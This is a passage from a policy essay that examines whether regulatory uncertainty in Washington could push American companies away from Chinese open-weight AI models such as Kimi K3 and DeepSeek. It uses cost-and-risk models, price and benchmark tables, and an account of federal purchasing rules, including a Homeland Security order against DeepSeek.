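# Can regulatory risk move companies away from Chinese AI models?

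## The claim, and how a company comes to run a Chinese model

A Chinese AI model is one first trained by a developer based in China, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. American companies increasingly use these models because they tend to cost less than American ones and are nearly as capable. Many are free to download, so a company can run one without dealing with its developer. Since 2025, officials in Washington have discussed ways to limit this use. One question is whether they would need a ban, or whether uncertainty about the law would have the same effect.

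In July 2026, Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, described how to move companies away from Chinese models: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" (quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). Regulatory risk is the chance that a present or future rule makes a technology costly, unlawful or disqualifying to use. A regulated enterprise is a company, such as a bank, hospital or federal contractor, that answers to a regulator or a government customer.

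Ball also thought the government could create too much risk. That would "scare off the hyperscalers from serving Chinese models" (the hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft), which would "drive startups to sketchier providers". A startup has no supervisor to fear and a lot to gain from a cheap model. If the big clouds drop the model, the startup will probably get it from a company with weaker security or looser handling of customer data. The government would then have made the use of Chinese models less safe without reducing it. Ball believed there was "a happy middle ground" between too little risk and too much.

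It is not entirely clear whether Ball was recommending this. The Decoder presents the passage as a prediction of regulation by "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". The wording is closer to advice, since Ball tells an imagined official what to do and what to avoid. But he does not say in the passage that the government should discourage Chinese models, and a person can explain how a policy would work without wanting it. It seems safest to read the passage as a claim about what would work.

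Ball's employer, OpenAI, has a stake in the matter because it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, though this doesn't affect whether the mechanism works. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement from the think tank where he had been working, gave his starting date as 6 July. OpenAI's public position is milder than its stake might suggest. A spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

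### Open weights

A language model takes in text, predicts a likely next word or piece of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, the weights stay with the developer or its partners, and customers send in questions and get back answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. As Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek*, anyone can then download, run and modify the model without going through the developer's app, but few developers also publish the training data and code. A company can therefore have the whole model without knowing what data and code were used to train it.

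Kimi K3 sharpened the American debate. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, according to TechTarget's *Kimi K3, Chinese open-weight models challenge AI status quo*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Willison, 2026). No authority can recall the copies companies have already made, so a government that wants to reduce the use of such a model has to influence the companies that run, sell or buy it.

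### Four routes to a Chinese model

The simplest way for a company to use a Chinese model is to open an account with the developer, either for its app or for its paid programming interface. Every prompt and attached document then goes to the developer's service. The user knows whose model it is and has a contract with the developer, though it is a foreign company. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a Bank of Italy paper (Taboga, 2026), lists three Chinese laws on intelligence, data security and cybersecurity that oblige such companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. Some models have been available only from the developer. Alibaba, for example, has tried keeping the most advanced version of its Qwen model on its own cloud, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*.

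With an open-weight model, a company can instead buy access from a host in the United States, a cloud or inference company that runs the model on its own machines. The prompts go to the host, and the developer need not see them. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* cites the China specialist Samm Sacks, who argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. That seems right about where data goes, but any flaws or backdoors in the weights would remain a concern on any server.

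A company that uses a Chinese model through a US host can hold the host to its promises on uptime and data handling. The host has less recourse if the model itself misbehaves. Moonshot AI, for example, gives no warranty and accepts no liability under the licence on its *Kimi-K3* page. A company that chooses K3 through a host knows which model it is using, but the people who use that company's product may not. The licence requires a product to display the name "Kimi K3" only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, and it exempts products that reach the model through one of Moonshot's certified partners.

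The same licence also requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months, including affiliates, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected notes that nearly every cloud platform selling models exceeds that threshold. Hosts of earlier open-weight models could download the file and start selling access without an agreement. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that a plain download might count as an exempt transfer of information, which courts might not let the government prohibit. The government could much more easily use sanctions, or the Commerce Department's power to block transactions, against a signed contract with a Chinese company. So for K3 the hyperscalers, which Ball wanted to keep in the market, are more exposed to some legal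 tools than a bank that downloads the file for its own staff, and the middle ground may be narrower than it was for K3's predecessors.

That bank would be taking the third route and running the model itself, on its own machines or, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes, on rented computing. If it uses its own machines, no outsider needs to see the data. The K3 licence exempts purely internal use from the separate agreement and the display of the name. At least the department that downloaded the model knows its origin. But the company has no supplier to blame if something goes wrong. "You do not buy it; you adopt it," Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechTarget, and he expects companies to underestimate the gap between the price of the download and the cost of ownership. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented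 data handling, indemnities and a counterparty they can hold liable. A downloaded file comes with none of these, and some regulated enterprises would presumably avoid it for that reason alone, whatever Washington did.

The last route, and the hardest to see, is buying a product that the seller built on a derivative model, which is made by further training or altering another model and is often released under a new name. For example, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model in 2026, and Lawfare reports that it was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues report that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025. That figure is a count of uploads, many of which may have few users, so it indicates what developers like to build on but is weak evidence of what companies run.

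When a company buys a product built on a derivative, its data goes wherever the seller runs the product. The seller is responsible for the product under its contract with the buyer. Neither of them can rely on the original developer's safety tests because, as Hogue-Spears told TechTarget, a fine-tune "produces a derivative the publisher never tested". Unless the seller keeps and shares a record of provenance (which original model the product is built on, and who made it), the buyer's compliance officer may not know that the model is Chinese, and so can't reject it for that reason.

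### How much cheaper, and how far behind

The size of the advantage matters because a company gives it up when it backs off. At release K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that combines several evaluations into one number. That put it third overall, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga sets out the prices of July 2026:

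| Model | Developer's country | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running the whole index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
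| Grok 4.5 | US | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

A token is a word or piece of a word, and a job costs the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the index, against a median of about 63 million for other models, which offsets much of its advantage in price per token. Running the whole index cost 29% less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published the day after the release show a saving of only about a tenth per task, $0.94 against $1.04. Just Security describes K3's price as dramatically lower than those of comparable American models, which is fair for Fable 5 but hard to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol. The really cheap Chinese models are weaker ones, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.04 per task. Grok 4.5, an American model that scored slightly below K3, cost about a quarter as much to run as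 K3.

Government testers found a wider gap in capability than the index did, though mostly on narrower tasks. A joint test by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI put K3 significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months on such tasks for the Chinese models just before K3. CAISI's broader evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put that model eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*), but it was cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks.

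Newer figures depend a good deal on how the gap is measured. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on 28 October 2026, giving 60% of the weight to questions that are private or have hidden answers, and more weight than before to practical, multi-step work. The best open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports a gap of 12 points on the new one, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The public questions may have inflated the open models' scores, or those models may be weaker at long practical jobs. Both changes were made at once, so the totals don't show how much each one widened the gap.

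Ordinary users see much less of a difference. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, the highest-ranked Chinese model in the week of 16 to 22 November was Kimi K3, in 22nd place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It scored 1488 points, against 1527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On this kind of scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. Prices are also falling on both sides. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max does a task for about 60% less than its predecessor, and OpenAI cut token prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by the Chinese state news site 新华网.

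A company that insists on open weights faces a different choice. The four highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* all come from Chinese developers. To avoid them, the company would have to use a weaker open model, or switch to a closed one and give up control of the machine it runs on.

### What would count as a shift

Ball's claim concerns risk, which several kinds of government action can create. A ban makes using a model unlawful. A binding rule short of a ban attaches a condition or a penalty to some uses or some users. A procurement rule, for example, sets terms for what a government buys or what its suppliers may use. A warning from an agency carries no penalty, though a supervisor or a plaintiff's lawyer may later ask why a company ignored it. Sometimes companies hold back before officials have issued anything, because they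 think officials may act. The plans that The Decoder describes cover most of this range, including sanctions, duties on hosts, security warnings and public pressure.

If federal contractors drop Chinese models because a contract clause forbids their use, that shows the clause worked but doesn't test Ball's more interesting idea. Better evidence for it would be a bank that drops the models when no rule requires it to, or spillover, where buyers not covered by a rule avoid the product anyway.

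A shift in adoption is a fall in the use of Chinese models compared with what would have happened without the regulatory risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so simple before-and-after figures can mislead. Suppose that banks' spending on Chinese models would have doubled in a year, but grew by only half under the threat of regulation. The risk reduced adoption, because spending is 25% lower than it would have been. Now suppose that spending fell by a quarter in the month when an American developer halved its prices. The price cut may explain the whole fall, with no effect from regulatory risk. A bank that rejects a Chinese model because it comes without an indemnity doesn't count as a shift either, since it would not have used the model even without the regulatory risk.

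One remedy is to compare regulated companies with similar unsupervised ones, before and after the risk appears. If the unsupervised companies also avoid Chinese models because of the risk, the difference between the groups shrinks and the method understates the effect.

The count also has to cover all four routes to running a Chinese model. A company that closes its Moonshot account and buys K3 from an American host has changed where its data goes, but it is still running a Chinese model. A company that replaces Qwen with a renamed derivative of Qwen is also still running one. Ball's version of the claim requires more than a fall in the total. Regulated enterprises have to stop using the models while the large hosts keep offering them, and startups must not drift to worse providers. If the total fell because the large hosts had dropped Chinese models, adoption would have shifted, but by Ball's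 own standard the policy would have gone too far.

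## Theory: how legal risk enters a purchasing decision

Whether a company backs off from a Chinese model depends on what it saves by using the model and on what it would lose if a rule went against it. Suppose it can save S dollars a year, compared with the next best model it would accept. Let p be the chance that, by the end of the year, the government adopts a rule that makes the company stop. The company would then have to spend M on migrating to another model, and it might also lose L in fines or cancelled contracts. On average the risk costs it p(M + L) a year, so it should adopt the model if

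S > p(M + L).

Dividing both sides by M + L gives the highest chance of a rule that the company will tolerate. Here are two companies with invented numbers:

| | Bank | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving, S | $8m | $0.8m |
| Cost of migrating, M | $6m | $0.2m |
| Fines or contracts lost, L | $34m | $0 |
| Highest tolerable chance of a rule, S/(M + L) | 20% | above 100% |

The bank adopts the model only if it puts the chance of a rule below 20%. The startup adopts it at any level of risk, because even if it knew the rule was coming, it would save $0.8m, spend $0.2m on switching away and end the year $0.6m ahead. This is the pattern Ball described, in which regulated enterprises avoid Chinese models while startups keep using them.

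Officials can deter the bank from choosing a Chinese model by raising either p or L. If the bank puts the chance of a rule at 10%, they could convince it that the chance is above 20%. Or they could leave its estimate at 10% and threaten larger contracts, which would deter the bank once L exceeded $74m.

S is easy to overstate. K3 is only 10% to 29% cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a bank would have to spend roughly $28m to $80m a year on Sol to save $8m by switching. If the cheaper Grok 4.5 would meet the bank's needs, K3 saves it nothing, and even the slightest risk should deter it. A bank that insists on open weights has more to lose by avoiding K3, because the best open models are Chinese.

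### The cost of leaving

Many hosts and developers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. That may be nearly all the startup has to do. A bank also has to retest the new model and approve it again. Suppose retesting and approval account for $5m of the bank's $6m switching cost. If standard interfaces removed the other $1m, the highest chance the bank would tolerate would rise only from 20% to 20.5%, because its caution comes almost entirely from L.

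Low switching costs matter more to a company with no contracts at stake. Suppose a manufacturer would save $1m a year by using a Chinese model, but would have to pay $5m to migrate away from it because the model is built into its factory software. It would decide against the model if the chance of a rule exceeded 20%. If a standard interface cut the migration cost to $0.5m, it would adopt the model whatever the risk. Keeping a second supplier ready has the same effect. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* recommends this for a different reason. Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to their country's most advanced models, including open ones. Preparing for such limits also reduces what a company would lose under a US rule.

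L depends on timing. If a rule gives companies six months to comply, and the bank can migrate in four, it pays M but loses no contracts. It has $8m to gain and at most $6m to lose, so it should use the model until the rule arrives. The threat of a rule changes the bank's decision in advance only if the bank fears that it could not migrate in time, or that someone would hold its past use against it. So a rule that comes with notice and a workable deadline should have little effect beforehand on a company like this one, however likely the rule is.

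A bank that already runs the model would give up the $8m saving by leaving now, and would also pay the $6m migration cost for certain. It should therefore stay as long as the expected loss, p × $40m, is below $14m, which means p is below 35%. If the risk is between 20% and 35%, a bank should keep the model if it already has it but should not adopt it otherwise. (This range is narrower for a bank that expects to migrate within a few years anyway.) The first effect of moderate risk is probably that fewer enterprises start using the model, whereas Ball talks of enterprises backing off.

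### American models carry legal risk too

The alternative to a Chinese model can carry legal risk too, which the calculation so far has left out. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. A bank that had built a service on Fable 5 lost access to the model without notice, whereas a bank running downloaded weights on its own machines can't lose them in this way. Axios' *The hidden risk of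 Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who expected that Chinese models "will be an attractive back-up" for some applications.

To allow for this, let q be the yearly chance that the government cuts off the American model, and let K be the cost to the company if it does. The company should now adopt the Chinese model if

S + qK > p(M + L).

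If q is 5% and a sudden cut-off would cost the bank $20m, the American model carries an expected loss of $1m a year, and the highest risk the bank will tolerate from the Chinese model rises only slightly, from 20% to 22.5%. But if officials make all AI regulation less predictable, they raise both sides of the inequality and would shift fewer companies than if they made only Chinese models look risky.

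### Waiting for the rule

A company can also put off the decision. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), a working paper published in a journal in 1983, works out when an investor should delay an irreversible investment. In each period, the investor either commits or waits for more information. Waiting has a cost, such as lost output, but the investor may learn that the project would have been a mistake. Bernanke's rule is to commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

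Suppose the government will decide in six months whether to issue a rule against Chinese models. If the bank waits, it gives up $4m of savings. If it adopts the model now and the government issues the rule, it loses $40m. It should therefore wait if the chance of a rule is above 10%, although it would accept a chance of up to 20% if it could not wait. If the decision is only a month away, waiting costs about $0.7m, so the bank should wait even if the chance is only 2%. The startup never waits, because a six-month delay costs it $0.4m, while a rule would cost it only $0.2m if it had already adopted the model.

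Under Bernanke's rule, only the possibility of bad news gives an investor a reason to wait, because an investor who waits can still go ahead if the news is good. A proposal that might end in either a ban or a generous exemption can therefore delay adoption even if the two are equally likely. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general account of corporate investment on this value of waiting, which can be large. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found that with reasonable assumptions an investor may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

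This applies less to adopting a model than to building a factory, because adopting a model is much easier to undo. A company that can switch by changing a few lines of code has little reason to wait, unless it could lose contracts for having used the model. A second limit bears more directly on Ball's idea, because waiting helps only if the company expects to learn something. Bernanke points out that uncertainty with no prospect of an early resolution does not affect the decision to invest. If officials keep the law vague indefinitely, the bank gains nothing by waiting and goes back to its original limit of 20%. A proposed rule with a date attached should therefore delay adoption more effectively than keeping the law vague permanently.

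Threats can also lose their effect if no rule follows. Bernanke describes an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, to which the investor adds one marble after each observation. Suppose a black marble stands for a year in which the government adopts a rule against Chinese models, and a white one for a year in which it does not. A bank that starts with one black marble out of four puts the chance of a rule at 25% and avoids Chinese models. After two years without a rule, it has one out of six, or 17%, and it starts using one. A bank that starts with five out of twenty also puts the chance at 25%, but after the same two years its estimate is still 23%. Most companies probably resemble the first bank, because they have little experience of rules on Chinese AI. They would discount empty threats quickly, but a single real penalty would also alarm them.

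### Rules that are vague once in force

A rule can be in force and still leave companies unsure what it requires. A supervisor might demand "appropriate" controls on AI models, for example, without explaining what is appropriate for a Chinese one. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, the working paper behind a 1986 article, analysed standards of this kind. In their set-up, a company chooses how far to go with some activity, x. Going further earns it more, B(x), but does more harm to other people, H(x). The company is liable if x is above a legal limit, and it learns where the limit is only after it has acted. F(x) is the chance that the limit turns out to be below x. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its expected profit is

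B(x) − F(x)H(x).

Now let x* be the level that is best for society, where one more step would add as much harm as benefit. The company's gain from taking one more step beyond x* is

[1 − F(x*)]H′(x*) − F′(x*)H(x*),

where the prime marks the change per step. The first part is the extra harm that the company expects to get away with, and it tempts the company to go too far. The second part is the added chance of liability multiplied by the whole bill, and it makes the company hold back. If the second part is larger, the company over-complies, meaning that it does less than would be best for society.

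Vagueness can therefore lead companies to over-comply or under-comply. Calfee and Craswell show that over-compliance can be quite likely even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. A lot depends on the penalty for a slight breach. If a company barely over the limit has to pay for all the harm, it has good reason to stay well within the limit. If it pays only for the harm beyond the limit, it pays almost nothing for a slight breach, and Calfee and Craswell find that vagueness then leads only to under-compliance.

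A bank can often use a Chinese model for some tasks and not others. Suppose it could use the model for ten tasks, each saving $0.8m. Five are internal, such as summarising documents, and each adds one percentage point to the chance that the supervisor finds a breach. The other five involve customers, and each adds four points. Any breach costs $34m, and switching models costs nothing. An internal task then adds $0.34m in expected penalties, less than it saves, so the bank keeps using the model for it. A customer task adds $1.36m, more than it saves, so the bank stops using the model for it, even though the supervisor might have accepted all ten uses.

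The result changes if the supervisor objects to where the model comes from. More testing would not change the model's origin, so the bank can lower its risk only by using the model less or not at all. A vague rule about origin should therefore lead more companies to drop the model than a vague rule about security, which should mostly lead them to test it more and use it for fewer sensitive tasks.

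Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty may change a company's compliance effort only slightly and still cost the company a lot. This helps explain why large corporations lobby for clearer rules and accept less favourable ones in exchange. A company that loses enough profit may also give up the activity altogether, which matters for Ball, who needs companies to change what they do. The bank with five internal tasks saves $4m and expects to lose $1.7m in penalties, a gain of $2.3m. If more uncertainty doubled the chance of a breach, each task would still be worth keeping, but the total gain would fall to $0.6m. If the yearly review of the model cost $1m, it would exceed that gain, and the bank would drop all five tasks.

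Vagueness in the law fails to deter companies when regulators seldom act, because F(x) is then small and extra caution can reduce it only slightly. A startup that no supervisor examines is in roughly this position.

### The compliance officer

In practice, the gains and losses fall to different people within the bank. The department that wants the model gets the $8m saving in its budget. The compliance officer who approves the model may be blamed for a breach but gets no credit for the saving. If the officer counts the losses in full but only a quarter of the saving, the highest risk the bank will tolerate falls from 20% to 5%. If the officer ignores the saving, it falls to zero.

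Calfee and Craswell make a related point in an appendix: risk aversion strengthens the tendency to over-comply when a liable company pays for all the harm. A risk-averse company will pay more than the expected loss to reduce its chance of liability. But they treat the company as a single decision-maker, so their result supports the point about compliance officers only by analogy. The officer's decision also isn't always final. A department with $8m at stake can appeal to an executive who is accountable for both profits and breaches. The effect is probably strongest for small savings that no one senior will fight for.

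### Who gains, and why identical wording can weigh unequally

American developers could profit from this caution. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argue that a company can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive, even if none of them leaves the market. This can be profitable immediately, whereas predatory pricing requires a company to sell at a loss to drive out competitors, in the hope of charging higher prices later. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the company that backs it almost nothing.

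A company that sponsors a rule may have to obey it too. In that case, it profits from the rule only if, at its existing level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. For example, if a rule adds 2% to an American developer's costs but makes Chinese models so much more expensive to use that the developer can raise its prices by 5%, the developer's profit rises.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes a similar complaint about Ball's prediction. He argues that diffuse regulatory risk would protect American companies without the proof of underpricing and injury that trade law normally requires, and that an outright ban would give a few of them a "legally protected moat". Salop and Scheffman's theory explains why an American developer might welcome such a policy, but it can't show whether the policy is justified, since a developer can profit from a rule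 that also addresses a real security concern.

The gain may also be small. Salop and Scheffman assume one dominant company with small competitors, whereas several large American developers compete for the customers who would leave Chinese models. If those customers moved to Grok 4.5, OpenAI would have paid for lobbying that benefited a competitor. Coate and Kleit tested the theory against two well-known antitrust cases, found that it fitted the facts of neither, and concluded that its practical uses are "extremely limited".

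A rule can have this effect without mentioning China. Suppose every bank must keep a file on each AI model it uses, describing the training data, the safety tests and the known weaknesses. An American developer that sells to banks will probably supply most of the file, and the bank spends $0.2m checking it. If the bank downloads a model whose developer supplies nothing, it has to run the tests itself, which costs $3m. This reduces the saving by $2.8m and lowers the highest risk the bank will tolerate from 20% to 13%. If the file must contain facts that only the developer knows, such as the sources of the training data, the bank can't complete it at any price.

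If the rule also covered the startup, the startup would drop the model even if it saw no chance of a ban, because keeping it would require an extra $2.8m and save only $0.8m. No level of risk alone would make it do so. Paperwork of this kind is largely a fixed cost, the same for small and large users. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier work concentrated on costs that rise with output.

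The extra burden comes from the missing documents, so buyers would also face it with an American open-weight model that lacked them. A Chinese developer could remove the burden by publishing proper documentation. A host could also test the model once and share the results. If fifty banks split the cost of a $3m test, each would pay $60,000.

### Hosts as a point of leverage

A government can't easily watch every company that downloads a model's weights. But it can find the large hosts, which have American assets and contracts and each serve many customers. Stout, who opposes restrictions on open weights, still thinks rules aimed at services and transactions have the best chance in court.

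In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In August 2026 Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) still listed the idea among the government's options.

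Liability would probably deter a host long before it deterred the host's customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among hosts, including specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks and the cloud giants, pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Most of the benefit therefore goes to customers. Suppose Chinese models earn a host $3m a year and save its customers a total of $60m a year, and a breach would cost the host $60m. The host should stop offering the models once the yearly chance of a breach passes 5%, even though its customers would still want them.

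The host could raise its prices instead. At a 10% chance of a breach, it expects to lose $6m and needs $3m more from its customers to break even. That is only a twentieth of what they save, so the liability would work like a tax. But customers might not pay the higher price if a foreign host, beyond the reach of American courts, offered the same model at the old one. Raising prices also wouldn't help if the order required a guarantee of security that no host could honestly give.

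This makes Ball's middle ground harder to find. In these examples the bank tolerates a 20% risk and the host only 5%, so a risk that grew steadily for both would drive out the host first. To deter banks without losing the hosts, the government would have to put most of the risk on buyers and little on hosts.

Pressure on hosts gives the government less leverage over models that companies can run themselves. Tom's Hardware doubts that the government could enforce a ban, because companies can download the weights and run them on private machines. This is realistic for a small model, but K3 is so large that it needs a lot of expensive hardware, so many of its users will depend on a host.

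### Predictions to test

If companies reason roughly in this way, the evidence should show several patterns:

- Federal contractors, and banks with small savings and large contracts at stake, should leave first. Startups without regulated customers should leave last, if at all.
- Companies that send their data to a Chinese developer should move to an American host before they give up the model, since the move removes some of the risk and may keep most of the saving.
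- New projects should fall off before existing ones do, and the gap should be widest where migration is expensive.
- Adoption should pause before a decision with a known date and recover if the outcome is mild. Repeated threats without action should have less and less effect.
- Vagueness should fail to deter companies that have only a small migration cost to lose, that expect ample notice, or that rarely face enforcement. It should also do less when American models look equally exposed to sudden government action.
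- If liability falls on hosts, the large ones should withdraw or raise their prices before most banks have decided to leave.

A company will probably hide its use of a Chinese model when it has a lot to lose from discovery but little chance of being discovered. Suppose a software supplier saves $1m a year by building on a renamed derivative of a Chinese model, and would lose a $10m contract if its customer found out. If the yearly chance of discovery is 5%, the supplier's expected loss is $0.5m, so it has a financial reason to keep quiet. Above 10%, it does better to switch. Checks on provenance would therefore matter more than a larger penalty for a breach that nobody can detect. A startup with no contracts at stake has no reason to hide its use. If companies are hiding their use, usage at the large hosts should fall while downloads and derivatives hold steady or grow. Companies moving openly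 to their own machines could produce the same pattern, so usage data alone can't distinguish the two.

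## The text of the rules: government purchasing

In theory, federal contractors should be among the first companies to give up Chinese models, but only those that drop a model their contracts allow would support Ball's claim. Identifying them requires knowing which developers the rules name and how far down the supply chain the obligations extend.

In early December 2026, none of the main purchasing rules stopped an American company from using a Chinese model in work unconnected with a government. They differ in what they do cover:

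| Rule | Developers covered | Downloaded weights? | A contractor's internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order, 2026 | DeepSeek and its affiliates | Yes, on civilian agencies' systems | Only in work on a federal contract |
| Pentagon contracting bar, from June 2026 | Alibaba, Baidu and others on a list | No | No |
| Second stage of that bar, from June 2027 | The same | Possibly, inside a product sold to the Pentagon | No |
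| 2026 defence act | DeepSeek and its owner, and apparently other Chinese developers | Yes, on Pentagon systems | Only in work on a defence contract |
| Virginia's ban, 2025 | DeepSeek | Probably not | Only on state equipment and networks |

### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order for federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the terms in detail.

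DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 directive against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Act created a council of officials from several agencies to investigate suppliers that may endanger national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council, which studies public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. A supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

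The government issued no public order under the Act for more than six years. The first, in 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. It covered only intelligence agencies and systems that hold especially restricted intelligence. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order took effect on 11 July, appeared on SAM.gov, the government's database for contractors, on 18 September, and has no end date. According to Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, the public entry gives no reasons and refers instead to a notice that the government sent to Acronis. Other suppliers therefore cannot tell from the entry what they should avoid doing.

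The DeepSeek order covers far more of the government, applying across the civilian executive branch except to national security systems and systems for that same restricted intelligence. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from all purchasing, including approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove from their systems any products made by DeepSeek or its affiliates, or built by other companies on DeepSeek's technology. Both requirements took effect immediately.

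The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may keep using DeepSeek. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out that the order also leaves out every other Chinese developer, although officials have similar worries about Moonshot and Alibaba. This order doesn't stop a civilian agency from buying a product built on Kimi or Qwen. Ball's claim needs the kind of spillover that would occur if contractors with only civilian customers gave up those models as well. If they instead replaced DeepSeek with Kimi, the order would have moved business from one Chinese developer to another.

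The order may not have changed much inside the agencies. Johnson reports that some, including the Commerce Department, had already blocked such models on their own initiative.

### Dates and exceptions

Accounts differ on when the order began. Bot Mutiny gives the original release date as 24 July 2026, while Johnson dates the Homeland Security secretary's letter to 26 June. By either account, the order had been in force for almost three months or longer when DHS published it.

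The date matters because, according to Bot Mutiny, an agency that wants an exception must ask for one within 60 days of the order's issuance. (Johnson instead describes a requirement to apply 60 days in advance.) Counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order was published; counted from publication, it is 19 December. The earlier deadline may have been fair to agencies, which presumably received the order in July, but a contractor that hoped its customer would ask for an exception could have learned of the order only after the deadline had passed.

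Exceptions also look hard to get. The agency has to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a function critical to its mission, so a lower price would presumably not be enough. It also has to propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, then approves or rejects the request in writing.

The two orders under the Act should make companies doubt that they will get enough notice to wait for an order before leaving. Contractors got no public notice of the Acronis order until ten weeks after it took effect, and they waited even longer for notice of the DeepSeek order.

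### What counts as built on DeepSeek

Most of DHS's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, it collects personal information when users open accounts, and what they type could reach the Chinese government. These reasons don't apply when an American host runs downloaded weights. Only one of DHS's reasons clearly applies in that case, which is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But agencies have to remove the models wherever they run on agency systems, so moving to an American host doesn't help a vendor with a civilian federal customer.

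The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", and DHS does not define the phrase. Here are some products that it might cover, starting with the clearest case:

- A chatbot that uses an unmodified DeepSeek model on an American host's machines is almost certainly covered.
- A startup's derivative of a DeepSeek model is probably covered too, because the startup could not have made it without DeepSeek's weights.
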